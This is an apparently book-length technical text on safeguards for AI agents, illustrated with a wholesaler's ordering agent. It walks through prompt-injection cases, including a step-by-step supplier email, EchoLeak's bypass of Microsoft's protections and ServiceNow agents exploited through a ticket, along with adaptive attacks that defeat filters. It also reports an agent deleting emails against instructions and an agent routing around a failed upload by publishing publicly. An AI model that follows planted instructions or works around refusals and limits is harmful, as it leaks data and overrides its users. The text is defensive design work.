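An approval should also apply to only one version of the data. Suppose the agent asks Ben at nine o'clock to approve an order for 300 cases of lemonade at €7.50 each, or €2,250 in total. The price rises to €9 at ten, and Ben approves the order at eleven without having seen the new total of €2,700. The application should store the values it showed him, compare them with the current ones just before it sends the order, and ask again if they differ. Hossain and colleagues likewise require a new check if the values in the call change after the review. As with version checks, the comparison should cover only the facts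 that the order depends on.

### An agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini at her home, had deleted her emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts from her posts that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

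The same set-up had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens earlier parts of a long session to make room for new text. She said her instruction was lost in the process, but she wasn't sure this was the whole explanation. She had earlier tried to delete all the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one.

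Her instruction was a requested pause, which existed only as a sentence in the context. An enforced pause is an application-level guardrail. It would have prevented the email-deletion function from running without a record of her approval, and compaction could not have removed that condition.

Yue's job didn't require an approval step. An agent that only suggests which emails to delete just needs to read them and save a list, so the safest arrangement would have been to give it no function for deleting them. The wholesaler sets this kind of limit by giving the five o'clock run `draft_order` but not `place_order`.

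Afterwards, the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved the rule about approval to its memory. But a saved rule is still text, and the agent can lose or misapply it as it did the original instruction. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports that the prompts she had used in her pilot did not work on the full inbox. Because a test on a small sample can miss such failures, the wholesaler should test an enforced limit with its full list of products and in sessions long enough to trigger compaction.

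### Stopping a run

According to Tom's Hardware, Yue told the agent twice, in different words, to stop. Neither message worked, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes by hand.

A typed "stop" has the same weakness as a requested pause, because it works only if the harness delivers it and the model follows it. A stop control should act on the code that runs the functions. When Ben presses it, the application refuses every further call from that run, whatever the model writes. The application also suspends the schedule and any event triggers that could restart the agent, and it stops any agents this one has started in the same way. Both planners should be able to use the control, including from a phone.

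Suppose Ben presses stop when the agent has sent four of its ten orders and the fifth is on its way. The last five will not go out, but stopping doesn't cancel the first four. The fifth is listed as "unknown", as in LEANGUARD's journal, until somebody confirms whether it reached the supplier. Ben needs to see right away which orders were sent, which were not, and which is unknown, or he may reorder something that is already coming.

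Stopping an agent between two steps that belong together can also do damage. If the agent cancels Friday's lemonade order to place a larger one, a stop between the two steps leaves the wholesaler with no lemonade. The application can treat such a pair as a unit and stop the agent only before the first step or after the second.

An agent that is refused one action may still pursue the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. An automated classifier blocked the attempt. If Ben rejects a lemonade order for €2,250, the agent might likewise split it into orders for €1,350 and €900. An automatic rule on the day's total would catch this. The application can also record Ben's refusal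 as applying to any further lemonade order that day.

### Drafts, saved states and compensating actions

Ben can undo a draft by deleting it. For other changes, the application can restore a saved copy of the earlier state or run a compensating action, a new operation that reverses the effect of an earlier one. For example, cancelling an order compensates for placing it.

The system described in *Planarian* combines saved states with compensating actions, because an agent may change both files on its own machine and records in an outside service. Restoring only the files could leave a report that disagrees with the database. The system works as follows:

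1. Between tool calls, it briefly freezes the agent's isolated workspace and saves its files and running programs. It also notes how many calls the agent has made to the outside service.
2. When the agent changes a database, a program between the two first copies the affected rows. It then makes the change and records which rows it touched. The database treats all this as one operation, so it can't make the change without saving the information needed to reverse it.
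3. To roll back, the system stops the workspace, reverses the later database changes from last to first, and restores the saved files and programs.
4. It tells the model what it has restored and what happened in the abandoned attempt. Without this, the context would still describe changes that no longer exist.

The system refuses to run any call to an outside service that it has no way to reverse. A rollback waits for running calls to finish and blocks new ones until the rollback is complete, so it can't replace a stop control that has to work immediately.

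Saving states this way added little time.

| Tasks | Extra time with this system | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nine system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | not tested |

The system is faster because it saves only what has changed since the previous copy, and it can often do this while the model is producing its next output. The researchers obtained these times by replaying recorded tool calls, so the results measure the system's speed, not whether a user would notice a mistake in time or choose the right state to restore. For outside services, the prototype can reverse only changes to SQL databases, a common type that stores data in tables.

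The design also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which is rarely true in a shared application. Suppose the wholesaler has 120 cases of mineral water, and the agent mistakenly records a delivery of 50 cases of iced tea as mineral water, raising the recorded stock to 170. Ana then books out 40 cases of mineral water for a customer, leaving 130. If the application undoes the mistake by restoring the saved row, the stock goes back to 120 and Ana's change is lost. Subtracting the mistaken 50 instead gives 80, the correct figure.

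For shared records, the application should therefore reverse only the agent's change rather than restore the whole record. This is harder for a text field. If the agent rewrites a delivery note and Ana then edits the new wording, the application can't remove the agent's change separately from hers, so it has to show her both versions.

### What nobody can undo

Once an order reaches the supplier, the application can only ask for a cancellation. The supplier may refuse, charge a fee or have already loaded the lorry. An email is even harder to take back. If the agent emails a hotel to say its Friday delivery is cancelled, a correction ten minutes later may arrive after the hotel has ordered elsewhere.

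For messages like this, L stays high, so asking is more likely to be worth its cost. If the wrong email would cost the wholesaler €1,500, p is 0.01 and d is 0.3, asking saves €4.50 on average for €2 of Ben's time. The application can also hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a planner can delete them like drafts. This delay helps only if someone is there to look, so messages written at five in the morning should wait until the planners arrive.

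A disclosure is permanent in another way. If the agent posts the lemonade price on the shared board, the application can delete the post, but Ben will still know that a case costs €7.50. The wholesaler can limit further harm by finding out who opened the post.

People may also act on a wrong figure before anyone corrects it. While the mineral water record showed 130 cases, Ana might have promised a hotel 100 of them for the next morning. The corrected figure is 80, so she is 20 cases short. The application can't withdraw her promise, but if it logs who opened the record while the figure was wrong, it can warn her in time to call the hotel or buy more.

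## Instructions hidden in the data the agent reads

An agent can also send a harmful message because someone outside the company planted a request for it in a text the agent reads. If a planted email asks for 2,000 cases of lemonade, the €2,000 limit blocks the order, but other planted requests break no rule about orders.

### One text for instructions and data

The model receives its whole context as one long text. Markers separate the instructions from the results of tool calls, and developers train models to give the instructions more weight. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the model prevents a sentence in an email from influencing the next tool call. The email has to influence that call somewhat, because the agent reads it to help decide what to do.

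Databases have a similar problem. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database command, someone can enter a command instead of a name. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that such strict safeguards don't carry over to language models, because ordinary language has no fixed format for a program to enforce.

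Whether an instruction is an attack depends on whether the writer has the right to give it, and the wording often doesn't show that. "Please deliver on Thursday instead of Friday" is a normal request if a hotel writes it about its own order, but an attack if a stranger writes it about the hotel's order.

A shared application makes the problem worse because outsiders can write to it through emails, support tickets and web forms. Their text stays in the records, so an agent working with a manager's access rights on Thursday can read a message sent on Monday. If new messages start a background agent, the sender also controls when it runs, which may be at night when nobody is watching.

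### A supplier's email, step by step

Suppose the wholesaler lets its overnight run use `place_order`, and each order includes a free-text note to the supplier. The lemonade supplier charges €7.50 a case and a rival charges €7.80. At 11 p.m., an email arrives from the lemonade supplier's address. Most of it is an ordinary delivery notice, but in one paragraph the sender asks what the wholesaler would pay elsewhere, wording the question like a routine ordering requirement.

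1. The new email starts a run.
2. `read_supplier_email` returns the whole message, and the harness adds it to the context.
3. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and calls `get_price` for the rival's lemonade.
4. It calls `place_order` for 180 cases at €1,350 and puts the rival's price in the note.
5. It records that it has ordered 180 cases of lemonade.

The supplier is on the approved list, the total is below €2,000 and the wholesaler needed the lemonade, so a policy check on those points allows the order. In the morning, Ana sees nothing unusual. But the supplier now knows it could charge almost 30 cents more per case, or nearly €54 on an order of this size, and still be cheaper than its rival.

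### The Rule of Two

The theft required private data (the rival's price), untrusted content (the email) and a way to send data out (the note). The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns it into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
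- it changes records or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, meaning a person's approval or another reliable check. The last property includes changing records, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

| What the wholesaler restricts | How | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | the overnight run reads stock and forecasts but no emails | the agent no longer reacts to a supplier's delay |
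| Private data | the model can't call `get_price` | it can't compare suppliers |
| Changes and messages | the agent only saves drafts, and a planner sends them | the planners' time |

Meta acknowledges several limits to the rule. It doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. Supervision fails if the user confirms a request without thinking, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did with a dangerous command. The rule also suits background work poorly, because asking a person for approval can be disruptive or ineffective. A company that reroutes lorries at three in the morning can't wait hours for approval, as the wholesaler can with its drafts.

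Counting properties per session can also give a false result, because records outlast sessions. Suppose one agent reads the supplier's email and saves a summary, and the next day another agent, which can read prices and place orders, reads that summary. Neither session appears to have all three properties, but the summary can carry the planted request into the second session. To apply the rule correctly, the application must record that the summary is based on an outsider's text and keep treating it as untrusted.

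### EchoLeak: data that left through an answer

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's own account of the attack. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the context. The researchers wrote a long email that touched on many office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it for many questions.

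Once the email was in the context, its text led the model to put sensitive information from that context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had several protections, and the researchers got past each one. A classifier that looks for injections missed the email because the email was worded like instructions to a human recipient. A filter removed outside links from answers but did not recognise every way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service fetched content from other addresses on request.

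Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a developer who looked only for functions that send messages would have concluded that the data could not leak. The wholesaler therefore has to count anything the browser loads when it displays an answer as a possible leak. Showing the agent's answers as plain text, without links or images, would close this route.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before its public disclosure on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the flaw register of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's repair supports Aim's account of the flaw.

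### ServiceNow: a ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow sells software for handling support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share tasks that one can't finish alone. AppOmni, which sells security tools for such software, describes how its researcher Aaron Costello exploited this. He used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and planted a request in the description of his own ticket.

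An administrator then asked an agent that sorts tickets into categories to process the ticket containing the planted request. This agent couldn't carry out the request, so the system brought in another agent that can read and change records. That agent read a ticket Costello was not allowed to see and copied text from it into his own ticket, where he could read it. In other tests, planted text led agents to give an ordinary user an administrator's role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

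This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the agents worked with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. He agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents on the same channel joined one team and could discover each other. ServiceNow left each customer to change its own settings, whereas Microsoft fixed its flaw for everyone. AppOmni recommends separate teams for separate tasks, and a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends emails. AppOmni describes only its own tests and mentions no customer who was harmed.

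### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Many defences try to make the model ignore planted instructions, or to detect them before the model reads them. A developer can mark untrusted text in the prompt, repeat the user's request after it, train the model on known attacks, or have a classifier inspect the text. Developers often test these methods with a fixed list of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can reword the message and try again.

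In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. In the automated attacks, a program proposed wordings, scored how close each came to success and used the scores to write better ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

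| Defence against prompt injection | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text, or repeating the user's request | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training the model on attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |

Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the most resistant let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary company procedures, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked harmless messages. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Attackers who knew how MELON worked beat it 95% of the time by writing text that took effect only in the first run.

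These attackers had a lot of computing power, and in the classifier tests they saw a confidence score after each attempt. An attacker who emails the wholesaler gets much less feedback. However, people in the competition succeeded in every scenario even with limited information, while the automated search had a success rate of only 69% on a selected subset. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

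Broader training may help more than training on a list of known attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on attacks that worked against its predecessor may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks and scenarios.

A more recent test supports putting the last check outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, leaked all their secrets. Ordinary code that checked answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when programmers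 can specify what to look for. It could easily find a password, but it might miss a price of €7.80 expressed as "thirty cents above yours".

### How often models still follow planted requests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant reading email or a program reviewing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it, as with Ana's normal-looking order.

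Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, someone who sent 200 emails would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Results from the competition give some support to this calculation, because successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts and did not level off.

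The attackers also saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while someone writing to the wholesaler would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this type, not an estimate of how often they happen. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, and all date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

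*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives a higher average. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs according to a model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to fixed checks. The average includes older and smaller models, so it is weak evidence about the best current ones. The attacks also disrupted legitimate work. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, by the judge's count.

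### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

A model may follow a request planted in the text it reads, so the application can have a model without tools do the reading. Willison proposed this arrangement, known as the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A planning model decides what to do and never sees the supplier's email. A quarantined model reads the email but can't call any functions, so a planted request for prices has no direct effect.

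CaMeL, a 2025 design, builds on this pattern. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the planning model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before anyone opens the email. For the wholesaler, the plan might be to read the email, extract the new delivery date, calculate the shortage and save a draft. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, using the quarantined model to extract the date and checking each function call before running it. The email can change the date, but it can't add a step that looks up a rival's price.

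According to *SPA* (2026), the interpreter also records where each value came from and which people or programs may receive it. Even if the plan needs the rival's price for a comparison, the interpreter can refuse to put that price in a message to the lemonade supplier.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces used to test NOMOS, and completed a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL requires someone to write the policies for each function. Its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

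An extension called multi-CaMeL, for agents that pass work to one another, sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). With this separation, the text of Costello's ticket in the ServiceNow case would have reached the second agent as data, not as part of its planning model's instructions.

### Following one label through the email

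Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It keeps the ordinary agent loop and labels all data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. As on the shared board, only people who may read every source may read what the agent makes from them. The result is also untrusted if any source is untrusted.

In the overnight run, the label of the context changes as the agent reads.

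| What the agent has just read | Is the context trusted? | Who may read what comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions for the run | yes | anyone |
| The supplier's email | no | Ana, Ben and the supplier |
| The rival's price, which only Ana may see | no | Ana |

The last row follows from {Ana, Ben, supplier} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}. The model then proposes the order with the price in its note. FIDES can apply two rules here:

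- An agent may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if trusted data led to it.
- Information may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

The order breaks both rules, because the context includes the email and the supplier is not on the list of readers. The application refuses the order without having to recognise the paragraph as an attack. If the email had instead asked for €1,900 of yoghurt, and the agent had read no prices, the rule about recipients would have allowed the order, but the rule about trusted data would still have blocked it.

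The same rule also blocks honest orders. If the email is an ordinary delay notice, reading it still makes the context untrusted, and the agent can't order anything afterwards. FIDES has a way around this:

1. The application stores the email under a name such as `email_1`, and the planning model sees only the name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether `email_1` announces a delay, and the application accepts only "yes" or "no".
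3. The planning model reads the answer.
4. It places the order if the wholesaler's policy accepts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source.

A single "yes" can't contain a request for prices. The supplier can still cause a false "yes", which might lead the wholesaler to order lemonade it doesn't need.

Labels also don't cover what people can infer from an agent's choices, such as which supplier it orders from. Costa and colleagues exclude these indirect disclosures from their guarantee because preventing them would block too many ordinary actions.

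The labels also have to be right. An email system can often verify the sender's address, but a verified message can still be untrustworthy if someone has broken into the supplier's account. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that designs like FIDES also assume the functions behave as their developers intended. If `read_supplier_email` labelled its results as trusted, both the theft and the yoghurt order would pass the rule about consequential actions.

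### What strict labels cost

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label rules, and none succeeded with the rules in force. Without the rules, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES because its planning model could open the hidden text. Like LEANGUARD's results against attacks, the zero depends on what the rules forbid, so the share of legitimate tasks completed is more informative. Task completion was measured with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

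| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents and email | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four workplaces, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent under the same rules but about 34 points fewer than the ordinary agent without rules. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused the names of stored data or opened text it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so a current one might lose fewer tasks to such mistakes.

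A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, though. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rule blocks the payment. A real bill gets the same label as a forged one, and the wholesaler would have the same problem if Ana asked the agent to pay whatever invoices had arrived.

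When the system in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) blocks an agent's call, it also gives the agent steps that would make the call acceptable. A person or a fixed rule may approve that exact call, or a trusted program may remove the private part of the data. Approval covers only that call and doesn't make the rest of the context trusted. The agent can also read risky text in a temporary copy of its session, which returns a short answer in a fixed format and is then discarded.

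The system also checks calls that read and send data in one step. Suppose the wholesaler had a function that fetched the price list and emailed it. Before the call, the context contains no prices, so a check on the current label would allow the call. APPA works out what the label would be after the function read the list, and refuses the call if the recipient is not allowed to see prices.

In the researchers' tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks, and no successful attack was observed in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent and typical, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 0.2%, and an attacker who adapts would look for unusual cases. The corresponding author works for Archestra, a company in this field, so independent tests would be useful.

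A company can also reduce the loss by dividing tools among agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that labels can block fewer tasks when only particular agents have sensitive tools. The analysis used no language model, so it doesn't account for the mistakes a model would add. At the wholesaler, one agent could read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with the product, the new delivery date and the number of cases. Another could read the form, look up prices and draft the order. The form would have no field for a planted request for prices, but a supplier could still give a false date.

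## Data that is old, contradictory or manipulated

An agent can place a wrong order because a supplier gave a false delivery date, or because a date that was correct on Monday has since changed. The date contains no instruction, and the agent is allowed to read it. Checks on instructions, permissions and spending may therefore miss the error.

### A source that has stopped updating

When the price feed is down, the policy check refuses an order because it can't calculate the total. A frozen feed is harder to detect because it still returns a number. Suppose the warehouse scanners lose their connection at five on Wednesday afternoon, with 420 cases of lemonade in stock. At nine on Thursday morning, `read_stock` still returns 420, although the early lorries have taken 90 cases. The agent has just received a figure that is 16 hours old.

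The usual safeguard is an age limit for each source. Once a figure is older than its limit, the application either fetches a new figure or does not use the old one. The application has to count a figure's age from when it was measured, here the last scan, because the figure may already be old when the agent reads it.

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, tested how much it matters to update stored data regularly. They simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts, and logged every change so that they could work out the right answer for any moment. An agent answered 180 questions from stored copies of the data. An answer counted as stale if it was wrong but would have been right when the system last refreshed the data.

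| Stale answers, out of 180 | Copies first made 1 day earlier | Copies first made 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refresh off | 7 | 45 |

With refresh on, the system updated staff records and licence assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. All four stale answers in the 28-day test came from prices. The system's copies of contract terms were 29 days old but caused no stale answers, because contracts rarely changed.

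The risk therefore depends on the age limit multiplied by the rate of change. If a price changes every 50 days on average, it will have changed an average of 7 ÷ 50 = 0.14 times since a seven-day-old copy was made. A contract that changes every three years will have changed about 0.03 times since a 30-day-old copy was made. The wholesaler should base its age limits on these rates, not on how important each kind of data seems.

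Short limits on data age require more time and money. If the wholesaler sells 2,000 products and the price service accepts 60 requests a minute, as the outside service in the simulation does, a full refresh takes about 33 minutes. A short limit also stops the agent more often when a source is late.

Singh and colleagues also found that a count of expired copies was useless as a warning. The count was zero with refresh on because nothing expired, and it was also zero with refresh off because the system no longer checked. They recommend recording when each source was last refreshed. Their test used one model and invented data, so it explains how stale answers arise but not how common they are in real companies.

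Models are poor judges of whether a reading is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested them on conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user came back to it after a short or long gap. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the models matched those judgements about as often as random guessing, which scores 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models little, while training for this task worked better. Later models may do better than these 2025 ones, but ordinary code can compare two times without any training.

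### Three correct figures from three different times

On Friday morning the agent plans the lemonade order from three figures. Each was correct when the agent or another program obtained it.

| Figure | Time | What the agent has | What is true at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 09:00 Friday | 340 cases | 340 cases |
| Price | 08:00 Friday | €7.50 | €8.50, since 08:30 |
| Expected sales until Tuesday evening | 22:00 Thursday | 450 cases | 380 cases, because 70 have already gone out |

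The agent adds the reserve of 100 cases and calculates 450 + 100 − 340 = 210, so it orders four pallets, or 240 cases, for €1,800. But the 70 cases that left before nine are still in the forecast and no longer in the stock, so the agent has counted them twice. The wholesaler needs 380 + 100 − 340 = 140 cases, which is three pallets, or €1,530 at the new price. Four pallets cost €2,040 at that price, so the order should have waited for a planner's approval.

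Each figure could pass its own age limit, since a forecast from the night before and a price from an hour ago are both fresh enough for most purposes. Version checks don't help either, because they detect changes to the application's own records, and here the agent has the latest stock figure.

One remedy is to read everything from a consistent snapshot, a set of values that all held at the same moment. At 22:00 on Thursday the stock was 410, so the right order is 450 + 100 − 410 = 140 cases. The older stock figure produces a better order here than a newer one because it dates from the same moment as the forecast.

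The snapshot doesn't keep the price from changing, so the application still has to fetch the current price just before it sends the order. It also has to store past values to build a snapshot, and an outside service may offer only its latest figure. The wholesaler could instead rerun the forecast at nine, which takes computing time and delays the order. If the wholesaler uses neither method, the application should at least compare the three timestamps and stop when they are too far apart.

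### A field that changes its meaning

In the apple juice order, the model left out a unit and misread the result. The same error can start in the source data. If the lemonade supplier begins to list prices per bottle, the price of a 12-bottle case falls from €7.50 to about €0.63 in the feed, and a very large order can appear to be under the €2,000 limit.

A range check, like the comparison of forecasts with recent sales, catches this. If the wholesaler sets the application to block any price change of more than 30%, it refuses €0.63 and accepts the real rise to €8.50, but it also holds up a genuine half-price offer.

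A field's meaning can change while its numbers remain believable. Suppose a software update changes the `stock` field from "cases in the warehouse" to "cases nobody has reserved". The figure for lemonade drops from 420 to 350, a fall of 17%, which is normal for that product. The forecast already includes the orders for the 70 reserved cases, so the agent counts those orders twice and buys four pallets instead of three.

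Here the application needs the field's definition. The warehouse system can send a version number for its data format, and the application can reject an unfamiliar version until a developer has read the description. This will also stop the agent after harmless updates, so someone has to be available to approve them.

Someone can also deliberately change how a metric is defined. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes a system that counts successful web requests. If somebody changes the rule so that "page not found" counts as a success, the raw data stays the same but the success rate becomes meaningless. The paper recommends auditing changes to such rules as well as to the data.

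### Figures altered by someone who gains

The wholesaler's agent might choose between two yoghurt suppliers by how often they deliver on time, using confirmations that the suppliers enter themselves. If one supplier makes 14 of 20 deliveries on time but records five of the late ones as on time, its rate rises from 70% to 95%, and the agent moves orders to it. A range check doesn't flag the false rate because 95% is a plausible value.

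An independent record, such as a warehouse log of when each lorry arrives, would expose the change, though keeping it would add some work to every delivery. Another check is whether one source supplies most of the evidence. The same paper on threat monitoring would treat it as a warning sign if a single account supplied 90% of the failures reported for a tool. At the wholesaler, that might be one customer account behind nearly every complaint about the rival's yoghurt, although a large customer making honest complaints could set off the same warning.

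A small share of false entries can make an agent's findings noticeably less accurate. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes an agent that reconstructs computer break-ins from activity records. When testers added forged network records equal to 5% of a day's total, the share of its findings that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. The forged records mainly added false events to the findings, and the agent still found nearly as many of the real ones. The records contained no instructions to the agent, only descriptions of connections that had never happened.

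The effect can be more serious when the agent also repairs the system. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that read a computer system's monitoring data, look for the cause of a fault and propose or carry out a repair. Some of that data contains text from outsiders, because when a request fails, a website may record what the visitor sent. The researchers used this to insert a false explanation of a fault into the records, along with a suggested repair that would weaken the system's security.

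The agents adopted the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attackers had no login and didn't know which agent they were dealing with.

This is close to prompt injection, but the planted text offers a wrong answer to the problem the agent is already trying to solve, rather than trying to replace its task. In a smaller comparison, the researchers used standard injected commands instead, and every attempt failed. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of them. Agents also tended to add true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact software version in use, which would make it more convincing to a person asked to approve the repair.

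The defence replaced every piece of outsiders' text with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent read the records. None of the attacks then succeeded, and the agents' normal work did not suffer in practice. Developers first have to find every place where an outsider's text can enter, and attackers can still use any they miss. The method also does not protect against someone who can alter other sources.

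Masking suits fault-finding because agents rarely need a visitor's exact words to find the cause. But the wholesaler's agent needs the delivery date in a supplier's email, and masking would remove it. The two models are also old now, and newer ones might reject more of the false explanations.

### The agent's own output as evidence

A false figure can enter the records without an outsider's involvement. Suppose the planners ask the agent to add a 10% margin to expected sales, and it saves the result in a field called `expected_sales`. The next morning it reads that field as the forecast and adds another 10%. If this repeats daily, a forecast of 450 cases becomes 495, then 545, and reaches about 725 (450 × 1.1⁵) after the fifth increase, even though actual sales haven't changed.

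A range check that compares each figure with the previous day's would miss the problem, because each rise is only 10%. Comparing the figures with actual sales would reveal it. The application can prevent the problem by labelling values the agent wrote and excluding them from the inputs to new forecasts.

Written notes can build on each other in the same way. After one late delivery, the agent might note that the lemonade supplier is unreliable. A week later it writes a summary based on that note, and the week after that it finds two entries that point to the same conclusion, although both are based on the same late delivery.

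Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, when somebody obtained it and what happened to it afterwards. If each claim has its provenance attached, the application can trace both entries back to Tuesday's delivery and count them once. Saving full copies of everything the agent read would take a lot of storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full data. Hashes are short codes calculated from the content that show whether it has changed. Developers still have to make every function pass this information on.

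Correcting an agent's notes is also harder than adding new ones. *STALE* (2026) tested agents on 400 scenarios in which a note they had stored about a user was no longer true. Models that recognised a note was out of date did not always apply the new information, and questions that assumed the old fact often misled them. The notes were about people, so the test is only indirect evidence about an agent that rereads its own forecasts. Results improved substantially when the system, as it saved a new note, decided which older ones that note invalidated. But wrongly invalidating a note would hide information that is still true.

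*StaleBench* (2026) examines an earlier step, whether a search of the agent's memory returns the current value when the memory holds both the old and new values. If the search returns only the old value, the model cannot detect the conflict.

### When two sources agree

A planner who doubts a price often checks a second source. This helps only if the second source's errors are independent of the first's. If two price websites are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only 1% of the time.

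| | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Two copies of one source | 90% | 0% | 10% |

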